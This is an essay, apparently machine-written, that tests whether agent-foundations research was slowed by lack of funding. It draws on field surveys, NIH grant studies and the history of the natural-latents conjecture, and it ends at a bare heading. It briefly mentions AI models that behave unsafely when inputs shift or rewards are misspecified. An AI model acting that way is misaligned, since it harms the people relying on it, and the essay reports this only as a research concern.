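# Agency-theory programmes since 2022 as a test of the underinvestment explanation

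## Agency theory and the claim that it was starved of money and people

Agency theory, which most of its practitioners call agent foundations, is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they form beliefs, make choices and model a world that contains them. It draws on probability theory, logic, decision theory and the theory of machine learning. Most people who work on it came to it because they worry about artificial intelligence. They want to know what a very capable goal-seeking system will do, and what would make it safe, before anyone builds one. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, a mathematician who leads one of the field's research programmes, describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is in, and uses those models to make long-term plans. This description covers people and would also cover aliens. She aims to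 turn it into a formal definition and work out what follows.

Agency theory has progressed slowly. According to the underinvestment explanation, this is mainly because hardly anyone was paid to work on it. Several programmes in or near the field have received new money since 2022, so the explanation can now be partly tested. It is easier to judge between this explanation and its competitors after seeing some of the mathematics.

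### The Bayesian agent and where it breaks down

The usual starting point is the Bayesian agent, which holds probabilities over a set of hypotheses, updates them by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Take a coin and two hypotheses about it. Under hypothesis A it lands heads 70% of the time, under B 30%, and the agent starts out undecided between them. After one head, Bayes' rule gives

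P(A | heads) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The agent's probability for heads on the next toss is now 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so it will pay up to 58 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if heads comes up. A second head would raise its probability for A to about 0.84. If A or B is true, then with enough tosses the agent's probability for the true one will almost certainly approach 1, and its bets will become about as good as those of someone who knew from the start which was true.

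That guarantee depends on the truth being on the agent's list. Suppose the tosses come from a trick machine that always alternates heads and tails. After each head, the agent puts 0.7 on A and considers heads more likely, but tails follows. The tail returns it to 50:50, where it has no opinion about the next toss. Bayes' rule never breaks this cycle, so even after a million tosses the agent is still wrong every time it has a preference. Adding "the machine alternates" to the list fixes only this case. The world is bigger than any list an agent can carry, so some other pattern will mislead it. One of the central questions of agency theory is how to choose well when every available hypothesis is false.

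The list must be incomplete partly because the agent is itself part of the world. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. But no program can compute AIXI's behaviour, so its list leaves out any world that contains AIXI.

Reasoning about itself can also lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent must take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, knows its own program, and decides by searching for proofs about what each action would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing, it takes the five. The sentence "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is then true, because logicians count any conditional with a false first half as true. Löb's theorem, which concerns self-referential proofs, implies that such a proof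 exists, so an agent that finds it first will take the five dollars without making a logical error. The problem is how the agent interprets "if". It needs an account of what would happen if it took an action that it provably will not take, and no one has an account that most of the field accepts.

A third question is how to translate concepts between minds. Two forecasters may give identical probabilities for every reading of a hundred thermometers, one by using a hidden quantity called temperature and the other by using an enormous table of correlations with no entry for temperature. Their predictions alone do not determine which feature of the table, if any, the word "temperature" refers to. Anyone who wants to instruct a machine whose concepts differ from their own has this problem, and would like a theorem giving the conditions under which two agents' concepts must correspond.

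### The field up to 2022

Work on such questions developed mostly around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit. Kosoy told Petillo that MIRI was at first just Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence in 2000, and that it found money for other researchers over the following years. They started well before the deep-learning boom and spent most of their time looking for a mathematical theory that would help make AI safe.

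Some of their results have lasted. Researchers around MIRI proved that two programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, if they can read each other's code and each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for putting probabilities on mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. It guarantees that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against those probabilities while risking only a bounded sum. The theorem remains valid, although the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of practical size.

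The list of open problems was longer. MIRI's original agenda included the questions of how an agent inside the world should learn about it, what the correct decision theory is, and how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. *Embedded Agency*, a long essay from November 2018, is among the first entries on the *Agent Foundations* index page of LessWrong, the forum where much of the field publishes. It covered mostly the same questions and added that of how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole. None of these questions had a settled answer by 2022.

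Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, named MIRI, Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke and Joe Halpern's at Cornell as the three main clusters of researchers in the field. He guessed that about half of the world's progress happened at MIRI, with what he called a relatively small staff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a census of organisations, lists ten full-time equivalents in agent foundations at MIRI and says this work closed in 2024, by which time the institute had turned to policy. If progress were proportional to headcount, which no one has shown, ten people at MIRI would imply about twenty worldwide. This estimate is very rough and combines sources from different dates, but a field of hundreds seems unlikely.

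Critch also scored ten research areas for neglect. He gave agent foundations 9 out of 10 for 2015 and 8 for 2020, and expected 7 in 2030. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, fell from 8 to 6 over the same five years, and he expected it to reach 2 by 2030. He therefore expected a lot of new effort to go into interpretability and very little into agent foundations. But he meant the scores to track whether an area had made adequate technical progress, so the high scores for agent foundations reflect its slow progress and can't explain it.

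### The underinvestment explanation

No one seems to have argued for the underinvestment explanation systematically and with evidence. Readers have to piece it together from scattered remarks, mostly by people who work on agency theory.

The closest thing to an argument is in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, 2023), a written conversation that assumes the field is worth strengthening and discusses how to do so. MacDermott reasons that most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals people don't want them to pursue, that existing formal theories of agency are of little help with this, and that better ones look feasible. His main reason for thinking them feasible is that "so far not that many person-hours have gone into trying to do ...". Agency seems to him like something that should have a nice mathematical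 formalism, and he considers the failure to find one only weak evidence that none exists, because so little effort has gone into looking.

Critch called the area "extremely neglected", and Kosoy told Petillo that "the main bottleneck is just in having more people working on this theory". In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) ended an account of his own research with the hope that the field might one day have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology.

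Together, these remarks make a respectable case. Theory is cheap, since it needs little beyond salaries. Discoveries in a young subject probably come from a small fraction of the people who try. That is why MacDermott wants many people from different areas of expertise, in the hope that a few will hit on something fundamental, and why Gietelink Oldenziel recommends thinking like a venture capitalist and spreading many narrow bets. As an invented example, if one researcher in fifty makes a fundamental discovery in a decade, a field of twenty has about a two-in-three chance of making none in that time, while for a field of two hundred the chance is below 2%. One should then expect thin results from a couple of dozen people over twenty years, even if the problems were quite tractable.

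Money has also clearly bought researcher time in at least one case. Kosoy had a career in software and did this mathematics in her free time until MIRI offered to pay her. A later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for work on catastrophic risks, let her go full time. She probably proved more as a result, though it is impossible to tell from her history how much more.

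The invented figures assume that the two-hundredth researcher is as good as the twentieth, and that researchers fail independently. If they all start from the same mistaken assumptions, two hundred may do no better than twenty. The claim that more money would bring in more researchers is also weakly supported. MacDermott counts person-hours and Kosoy counts theorists, but neither says that a lack of money for salaries keeps those numbers low. Both also work in the field that would get the money. That does not make them wrong, but an outside estimate would be worth more, and there does not appear to be one.

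### Rival explanations

*Deconfusion*, a short web introduction to the field written from inside it, explains the delay differently. It says that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but that the work has not succeeded because "we are still very confused about how to properly think about it". On this view, the field lacks the right set of definitions, and it is unclear that more people would help much before someone finds them.

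Altair describes his working life in much the same terms. He thinks agency theory is odd because it studies a real phenomenon mathematically while its practitioners are still unsure which mathematical objects to use. After more than three years on his project, he had no theory developed enough to support strong claims, and he would not have been surprised to need a few more years. He takes comfort from the theory of computation, where Alan Turing found the right definition by thinking and a great deal followed from it. Two readers weakened the comparison by pointing out that, as far as they knew, Turing was working on David Hilbert's problem in pure mathematics and was not trying to build better computers. Altair conceded that he was not confident of his version. Mateusz Bagiński, a sympathetic reader, raised the more awkward possibility that agency may resemble the subject matter of complex-systems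 research, where one can prove some neat things but has to observe and simulate the rest.

A problem can be both hard and understaffed, and Altair holds something close to that view. The disagreement is over how much more the field would prove with ten times the people.

A harsher explanation is that the work gets no feedback from reality. The fullest statement of this view came in response to Altair's post. Altair had written that he cannot think how experiments would bear on his work, and that he has never thought "what I need now is to run an experiment". He says that powerful agents do not exist yet and that present AI systems do not show the phenomenon he is after. He believes that he already has the information he needs and only has to understand it.

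A long anonymous comment beneath the post disputes nearly every step of this argument. The critic argues that for each simplified model that captures a complicated system, a million similar-looking ones do not, and only contact with data can tell them apart. On this view, people who admire the usefulness of pure mathematics in physics are looking only at the structures that worked, while most elegant structures never describe anything. The critic also says that researchers already have subjects for experiments, since humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and language models are cheap to query. If we can't learn anything about either from a theory of agency, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous machine. The critic also raises the question of how far the systems we care about behave like agents in the first place, which no theorem can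 answer alone.

Another reader, aysja, answered with concepts that began as armchair reasoning: Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity, information theory, Turing machines, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. The critic replied that these succeeded because scientists later tested them and threw out the versions that failed. That is a fair reply for the physics, but not for Turing machines, since no experiment refined them.

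Altair explained that by experiments he had meant things like training a neural network, and that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. He said that once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. This narrows the disagreement to how long a theory may go untested before outsiders should lose patience. Nate Showell, in the same thread, compared the field to string theory and asked to see testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Cole Wyeth offered one he had already made, that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at approximating an idealised form of universal prediction. They apparently do, though he called the evidence very loose. The critic's comment also quotes Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, against reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics, but Ngo wrote underneath that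 he has since changed his mind dramatically and now holds something close to the view he used to criticise.

It is also possible that the theorists study the wrong object. The forum post *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* states its thesis in its title. Its author believes that thinking can be largely separated from wanting, finds designs made of many separate modules persuasive, and would prefer a field called "Foundations of Intelligent Systems". If that is right, theorems about ideal goal-pursuers may be correct but describe nothing that anyone builds. In her conversation with Petillo, Kosoy defends the theory's generality on the grounds that today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to very powerful AI. She also wants the theory to cover humans, because she hopes to use it to work out what they value. This is a better answer to the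 objection that the theory ignores current models than to the objection that future models will not be agents.

The last rival explanation is that the field needs more people but money probably won't bring them. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote, "You don't convince academics with money. You convince them with ideas." He thinks an established researcher has to believe that the problem is tractable, interesting and suited to the methods they have spent years learning. He also wants recruits who care about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), think it needs conceptual progress, and accept that large language models matter. He finds that many candidates fail at least one of these requirements.

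Ammann had asked the group what they would do with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. MacDermott proposed sending junior people who know the alignment literature to assist senior scientists in neighbouring subjects, reversing the usual training programme, in which the senior person already works on alignment. Ammann thought workshops and conferences would matter more. Both would use the money to find people and explain the problem to them, which suggests that neither thought there were many qualified theorists who lacked only a salary.

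Money might instead pay for AI labour. Replying to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a March 2026 forum question, one researcher reported that language models were good at surfacing known facts and sometimes completed a dense but conceptually simple proof, but were almost always useless for anything novel. It was still too early to judge the newest models.

### What should happen when money arrives

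None of these people put their view as a forecast about funding, so the predictions below are inferences from what they did write.

| Explanation | What new money should bring |
|---|---|
| Underinvestment | More researchers fairly soon, then more theorems, including some on problems that had stood still for years |
| Intrinsic difficulty | More researchers and more attempts, with definitions that keep changing and little movement on the core problems |
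| No feedback from reality | Correct theorems without confirmed predictions, and faster progress only where the money also pays for experiments |
| Wrong object | Correct theorems about ideal agents that do not fit real systems, and successes where researchers study something other than agents |
| Scarcity of suitable people | Vacancies, or grants to people already in the field, and output that depends on a few names |

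Some of these outcomes would fit more than one explanation. Theorems that no one uses, for example, could result from a lack of feedback or from a wrong choice of object. Believers in underinvestment can also answer any disappointment by saying that the sum was too small, and they can keep saying so for a long time if the standard of comparison is nuclear physics. Their explanation can be tested soon only if it implies that moderate sums should already make a visible difference.

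Several ideas in the newly funded programmes also predate their funding. In the late 1980s, James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded computational mechanics, the theory of the least information an observer must keep to predict a process optimally. In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of probability distributions for cases where no hypothesis fully describes the world. The beginners' video series on infra-Bayesianism that appears on *Agent Foundations* existed by September 2022. John Wentworth was writing about natural abstractions, the parent idea of natural latents, before 2022. The mathematical verification of software, on which the British research agency ARIA built its Safeguarded AI programme, goes back to the 1960s. Only the funding, organisation or present form of these ideas is newer, so the new money can explain at most how fast people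 developed them afterwards.

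## How the explanation can be tested, and what money and staff have done since 2022

The underinvestment explanation depends on new money increasing the number of researchers and on their work bringing results sooner. But a grant may only replace money that the same person would have found elsewhere, which leaves the number of researchers unchanged. Or a programme may hire good mathematicians who spend years discovering that its approach does not work.

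Testing the underinvestment explanation requires knowing how much money and how many researcher-years a programme actually received, which may be far less than its funder announced. It also requires counting results, meaning proved theorems, confirmed predictions or usable tools that outsiders can check. Research plans and blog posts about promising ideas do not count. To tell whether results have sped up, one needs the earlier pace of the same programme before it received the money, or the pace of similar work that never received any. The test must also allow for delay, since a theorem that appears a few months after a grant probably rests on earlier work.

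Even with all of these numbers, a small programme gives weak evidence. As an invented example, suppose a group solves one open problem every two years on average, new money doubles this pace, and solutions arrive at random. Over four years, the funded group should solve about four problems instead of two. But it would still have a 43% chance of solving three or fewer, and without the money it would have had a 14% chance of solving four or more. Because one group's four-year record can easily mislead in either direction, the kind of results it produced matters a lot.

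### Four measures

Counting papers and posts would be easier. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third annual survey of technical work on AI safety, arranges about 800 links by research agenda. It lists ten outputs for natural abstractions, six for Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, and 44 for sparse coding, which breaks a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

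These numbers mean little because the outputs they count vary so much. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the ten outputs for natural abstractions include a paper by John Wentworth and David Lorell on natural latents, Sam Eisenstat's paper on a theory of concepts, and a post by Abram Demski with the same main title as Eisenstat's paper. They also include a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, whom the reviewers do not name among the agenda's researchers. One of the six outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda is the forum's index page for infra-Bayesianism, and it counts as much as a paper by Alexander Appel and Kosoy that proves bounds on how badly an agent can do. By the reviewers' own staff estimates, there are two outputs for each learning theorist and less than one for each person in sparse coding, but this does not show that the theorists learned more. Money can also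 raise the count without adding knowledge, because funders want progress reports and a paid researcher has more time to write posts.

Four other measures come closer to what the underinvestment explanation predicts. One is whether a programme delivered what it promised. Most proposals and research agendas name some expected outputs, and anyone can check later whether they exist. This check exposes groups that are active but make no progress. However, it also rewards groups that promise little and penalises those that sensibly drop a bad goal, so it should not be the only measure.

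Another measure is how many named open problems a programme has closed, and how long each had been open. An open problem is a fairer target than a promise because someone wrote it down before anyone knew the answer, and a disproof closes it as well as a proof does. The time matters because the underinvestment explanation is a claim about speed. If problems that had been open for eight years before the money arrived were closed within two years of its arrival, that would be strong evidence for underinvestment. But problems vary enormously in size. "Find the correct decision theory" has been on the field's list from the start and is closer to a research area than a single problem, while some of the conjectures that researchers post with a cash prize might take a good mathematician a week.

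It also matters whether a result has passed outside checking. A referee, a sceptical reader or a proof-checking program can check a theorem's proof. Predictions should be tested by people with no stake in the theory, preferably on systems that its inventors did not choose. Checking shows that a result is correct, but a correct theorem may still not describe anything people care about.

That last possibility is the reason to measure uptake, the use of a result by people outside the programme. Using a theorem to prove something else or running a tool on one's own problem counts as uptake, but a citation in a list of related work hardly does. If a programme delivers what it promised, resolves its open problems and passes its checks, but no outsider uses its results, then the field had enough people to prove theorems and lacked something else, perhaps testing against reality or the right object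 of study.

### What happens in other sciences when funding changes

Economists of science have studied the general form of this question for years, often using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Comparing all scientists who win grants with those who don't would be misleading, because reviewers try to pick the better scientists, who would have done better anyway. But the NIH ranks applications and funds them roughly in order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it, so comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment.

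Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years. This was an increase of about 7%, which implies that the typical applicant would have published about fourteen papers without the grant. The effect was small both in a plain statistical comparison and in one designed to remove differences between successful and unsuccessful applicants.

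The grants may be better value for money than this finding suggests. The losing applicants kept doing research, and the finding makes sense if many of them got money from someone else. Jacob and Lefgren therefore measured what one more grant adds in a system with many funders, which is very different from what would happen if no one funded these scientists. A grant also supports students and technicians, whose papers may not carry the applicant's name, so counting only the applicant's papers probably misses part of the output.

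Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced the money further, from NIH grants to the resulting papers and then to patents that drew on those papers. They divided NIH spending from 1980 to 2005 into about 14,000 cells, each covering one disease, scientific approach and year, such as cancer, cell signalling and 1990. They then looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off and assumed that chance decided which side an application fell on. If a cell had ten applications in this window, they would expect five to be funded. If seven were, the cell had a windfall of two grants, and the researchers could see whether more patents followed.

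The windfalls seem to have been random. A windfall in one year was unrelated to the cell's funding in the year before or after, and among the funded applications in the window, those with better ranks did not produce significantly more papers or patents. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 additional private-sector patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure is net of any company research that public money displaced, because the researchers also counted related patents that did not cite NIH work.

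Half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one whose institute had paid for the research. Of the grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985, only about 20% had produced research relevant to a patent ten years later, although that share was on course to reach almost 40% for grants from the early 1990s. After twenty years, patents for approved drugs had cited research from fewer than 5% of grants. After about fifteen years, patents had cited research from over 60% of the grants for allergy and infectious diseases but only 20% of those for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to how well the two institutes spent their money, since some diseases are easier to make progress on.

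Neither study measures the cost of getting scientists to work on something new, which a field that wants to recruit needs to know. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) describes his study of NIH competitions that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated constraints on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work moved closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

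Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to enter to estimate how much money it would take for them to change direction. He knew how much each competition offered and how closely its topic resembled each scientist's published work. To change their research by about 30%, which is common in his data, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, says that scientists do respond to the sum on offer, but far less than to the closeness of the topic to their earlier work. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity is about a hundred times that of being at the 80th.

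Targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, according to *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), because the scientists who pursue them appear to be more productive.

### From biomedicine to a few dozen theorists

All this evidence comes from large, established sciences with expensive laboratories, which agency theory resembles in only some respects. The small effect that Jacob and Lefgren found is probably the least transferable. The unsuccessful applicants in their study were professional scientists who had jobs and could apply to other funders, whereas an agency theorist without a grant may have only free time for research, as Kosoy once did. A first full-time salary could easily make more difference to such a person's research than an extra NIH grant makes to a professor's. By 2025, the learning-theoretic agenda had four named funders and about three full-time researchers.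 The same reasoning does not apply to the fourth grant, because the other funders might have covered the gap without it.

The cost of redirecting scientists is more relevant, and it supports Gietelink Oldenziel's remark that ideas, not money, convince academics. Myers estimates that shifting one biomedical scientist by 30% takes eight times Ammann's imagined $500,000. Theorists should be cheaper to move because they have no laboratory to rebuild, but they still have to give up years of specialised knowledge and a reputation among people who share it. New money will probably attract students first, since they have much less to lose, but the field then has to wait while they learn. Myers also writes that he knows of no grant meant solely to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. MacDermott's plan to lend junior assistants to senior scientists would come fairly close to one.

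The fading effect suggests testing whether researchers stay in agency theory after their grants end. If they leave, the money will have drawn them to the field for only a few years. Most of the new programmes are too recent for anyone to apply this test yet.

Patents are a poor guide to how long a theorem takes, because a proof needs no clinical trial or company investment. They are a better guide to uptake, which also depends on other people finding a result and seeing a use for it. A lack of uptake by 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against a programme that started in 2023, while a missed deliverable is stronger evidence because the programme set its own deadline. The many patents for other diseases are also a reason to look for uptake well outside AI safety, since a theorem about latent variables, for example, might turn out to be most useful in statistics.

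Agency theory has no funding cut-off that researchers could use to compare applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who won one. Its funders are few, often know the applicants, and do not publish ranked lists of the people they turned down. The nearest substitute is to look at work on agency theory by people who did not get the new money, but they may differ from those who did in many ways besides funding.

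### Money and staff since 2022

In February 2022 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX started the FTX Future Fund, which by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and many of the people it had promised money never received it. This makes 2022 an awkward baseline, because a group that grew in 2023 may only have been replacing grants it had lost.

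A few philanthropic funders remained. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many to individuals. The Astera Institute, a private foundation in California, supports work on the geometry of neural network representations.

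Public money came later, and mostly from Britain. ARIA began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on making it safe, launched its Alignment Project with about £15 million, and partners have since added more.

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much of this went to agency theory in any one year, but most of it clearly went elsewhere. In *Learning Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, UK AISI seeks work on how training affects the way a model behaves in new situations. It is concerned about models that do well on their training objective and then act unsafely when the inputs change, when an adversary writes the prompt or when the reward was badly specified. A theorist of agency could apply under this heading, but so could many people who study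 ordinary neural networks and have no interest in what an agent is.

About 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives 620 for 2025, well above the 484 that its author's earlier model had predicted. The field as a whole therefore roughly doubled in three years, growing faster than its earlier trend.

The figures for individual agendas are much rougher. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed Altair's group, now called Dovetail, as having 1–10 full-time staff. Altair corrected this to an average of two over the year. The 2025 edition, the source of the entries below, repeatedly gives the same wide range. The entries cover agency theory, some neighbouring mathematical work and, for comparison, sparse coding.

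| Agenda in 2025 | Full-time staff | Funders named | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (general) | no estimate | none | 10 |
| Tiling agents (agents that modify themselves but keep their goals) | 1–10 | none | 4 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | none | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving | 6 |
| Representation structure and geometry (includes computational mechanics) | 10–50 | Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving, academic groups | 13 |
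| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety process works given enough resources) | 5–10 | UK AISI | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations (formal accounts of why a network behaves as it does) | 1–10 | none | 5 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | nearly all of them | 44 |

The reviewers write that they are "not specialists in almost any of it" and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information and expect that they mainly captured research that already fits into a paper. A reader from the company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work had correct links but invented titles, and listed a critique that did not seem to exist. A blank under funders means only that the reviewers named none, so some of these researchers may well have had grants. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the review, also funds several of the agendas in it.

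Even so, the three agency-theory agendas with estimates in the table add up to roughly 5 to 23 people. The entry for general agent foundations lists eight people, but Demski also appears under tiling agents and Eisenstat under natural abstractions. The total seems to be about ten to thirty people, or up to twice that if the field is defined more broadly. The equally rough figure for MIRI's time was about twenty. So the number of agency theorists may not have grown since 2022, while technical AI safety doubled.

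This makes the underinvestment explanation harder to test, because it suggests that much of the new money went to replacing people who had left or to existing researchers, and that the field as a whole has not yet had a large increase in resources. A few programmes have had one, at least by the field's standards, and the explanation has to be judged mainly by their results.

The programmes also differ in how much of their work is agency theory. Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism clearly belong to it, since they address the translation of concepts and the problem of false hypotheses. Computational mechanics is a theory of prediction, which is only part of what an agent does, and most of the people listed under it in the table study network geometry with other methods. ARIA's programme is further from agency theory. It is part of what its supporters call guaranteed-safe AI, the attempt to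 prove that an AI system's outputs meet a formal specification, on which somewhere between ten and a hundred people work. If that kind of research has sped up, then money can speed up mathematical work for safety, but it would not follow that with more money we would have understood sooner what an agent is.

### Other things that could speed up results

Funders try to back programmes that are about to succeed. If they choose well, funded programmes will do better than others even when the money makes no difference. A finding by Azoulay and colleagues suggests that this worry can be exaggerated. Their estimate of the effect of funding hardly changed as they added more detailed controls for the prospects of each disease and method. One explanation they offer is that the NIH could not tell in advance which areas had the most potential. Perhaps the funders of agency theory cannot either, although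 their task is easier because several of these programmes had already published mathematics they could judge. A fair comparison should therefore measure each programme's progress from what it had already achieved when it received the money.

Programmes also change their questions, as ARIA's did. This is often the right decision, but it changes what they have promised to deliver. A programme that replaces a hard goal with an easier one may meet every deliverable in its final plan but few in its first. Evaluators can account for this only by scoring the programme against both plans and recording who made the change and why.

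Theory can take years to produce results after it is funded. New money reached most of these programmes between 2022 and 2025, so even the earliest funded has had only about four years. Computational mechanics existed for more than three decades before anyone used it to make predictions about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A sceptic in 2010 could have called it a failure in this respect. But a theory's defenders can always ask for more time, just as they can always ask for more money, so the dates a programme set for itself are also useful for judging its progress.

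The newest confound is that AI systems have become good at mathematics. In July 2025 an experimental system from Google DeepMind scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal. By the end of that year a reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* pointed to a version of DeepSeek's V3.2, a model anyone can download, which apparently performed at the same level. Models have improved greatly since and now contribute to research mathematics.

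Much of agency theory consists of looking for precise statements to prove, which olympiad problems already provide. This difference fits the March 2026 forum report that models hardly ever helped with anything new. AI help should therefore show up first in settling well-posed conjectures and checking proofs, and the machine-checked proof about natural latents is the kind of work where one would look for it. If the main obstacle is finding the right definitions, such help will produce many more theorems but little progress on the central questions.

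AI assistance also bears on the underinvestment explanation, because a capable mathematical assistant adds cheaply to a very small workforce. If a shortage of working hours held agency theory back, the field should speed up now even where no funder has intervened. That would support the claim about labour but make the grants look less important. AI can have contributed little to theorems proved before the middle of 2025, so a programme that sped up in 2023 or 2024 did so for some other reason. Later work by funded theorists is best compared with work by theorists who had access to the same models but none of the new money.

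## Natural latents: one theorem claimed, lost and proved again

Natural latents are meant to solve the problem of the two forecasters who predict the same hundred thermometers with different concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who lead this work, look for a property that people could check in their own concepts, without examining anyone else's, and that would guarantee that those concepts can be translated into another person's.

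The history of their main conjecture is unusually well documented. They offered a prize for a proof in April 2025, announced their own proof that August, and withdrew it after two readers found an error. In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof. Over those sixteen months, salaries, prize money, outside readers and AI models could all have contributed to proving the same conjecture.

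### Entropy and mutual information

The definitions use two quantities from information theory. The entropy of X measures how uncertain one is about X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y, and if it is zero, Y determines X.

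Mutual information measures how much two variables reveal about each other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of the toss that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who hears the report still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the toss, so X and Y share 0.531 bits. The conditional version, I(X;Y|V), measures how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows V. It is zero when V accounts for the whole connection between X and Y.

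### Two kinds of natural latent

A latent variable V is an unobserved quantity used to explain two observations, X and Y. Three numbers measure how far V is from being natural. The mediation error, I(X;Y|V), is the dependence between X and Y that remains once V is known. The redundancy errors are I(V;X|Y) and I(V;Y|X). The first is the information X adds about V once Y is known, so it is zero if Y alone is as informative about V as X and Y together.

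Temperature nearly meets all three conditions for two separate chunks of a gas. A physicist can estimate the temperature well from either chunk, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by looking at the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call a V with small errors a stochastic natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that set out the theory, presented its handling of approximation as the major piece missing from earlier work on natural abstractions. But anyone can attach unrelated random digits to V without changing any of the three errors, so most of a stochastic natural latent may be irrelevant. Two people could each have one without either being able to work out the other's.

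A stricter definition, developed in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, existed by July 2024. A deterministic natural latent Γ has the same mediation error, but its redundancy errors are H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y). These are small only if someone who sees either observation can work out nearly all of Γ, which rules out the junk. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors at most as large. The open problem was whether the reverse holds, at least roughly.

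### A coin thrown in two long runs

The usual example is a coin or die of unknown bias. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and X and Y are the numbers of heads in two successive runs of 1,000 throws. A direct calculation shows that X and Y share about 3.9 bits of information.

The exact bias explains all of this, since anyone who knows it learns nothing about the second run from the first. Its redundancy errors are about half a bit each, because a second run of equal length shrinks the margin of error on the bias by a factor of √2. But the exact bias is not a deterministic natural latent, because no run of throws can determine its hundredth decimal place.

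The obvious remedy is to round the share of heads. We can divide the range from 0 to 1 into about twenty intervals, somewhat narrower towards the ends, and define Γ as the interval containing the share of heads in the first run. The second run usually gives the same interval and occasionally a neighbouring one. The table compares this choice with some alternatives.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors (bits) | Total |
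|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias, by the stochastic definition | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of heads in the first run, rounded to one of about twenty intervals | 0.5 | 0 and 0.7 | 1.25 |
| Whether heads or tails won the first run | 2.9 | 0 and 0.06 | 3.0 |
| A constant, which contains no information | 3.9 | 0 and 0 | 3.9 |

Coarse rounding makes Γ easy to recover from either run but leaves more of the connection between the runs unexplained, and fine rounding does the opposite. With about twenty intervals, the total of these two errors is only a quarter larger than with the exact bias. The conjecture was that something similar is possible for every pair of observations and every stochastic natural latent, including latents that aren't numbers and so can't be rounded.

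### The translation theorem

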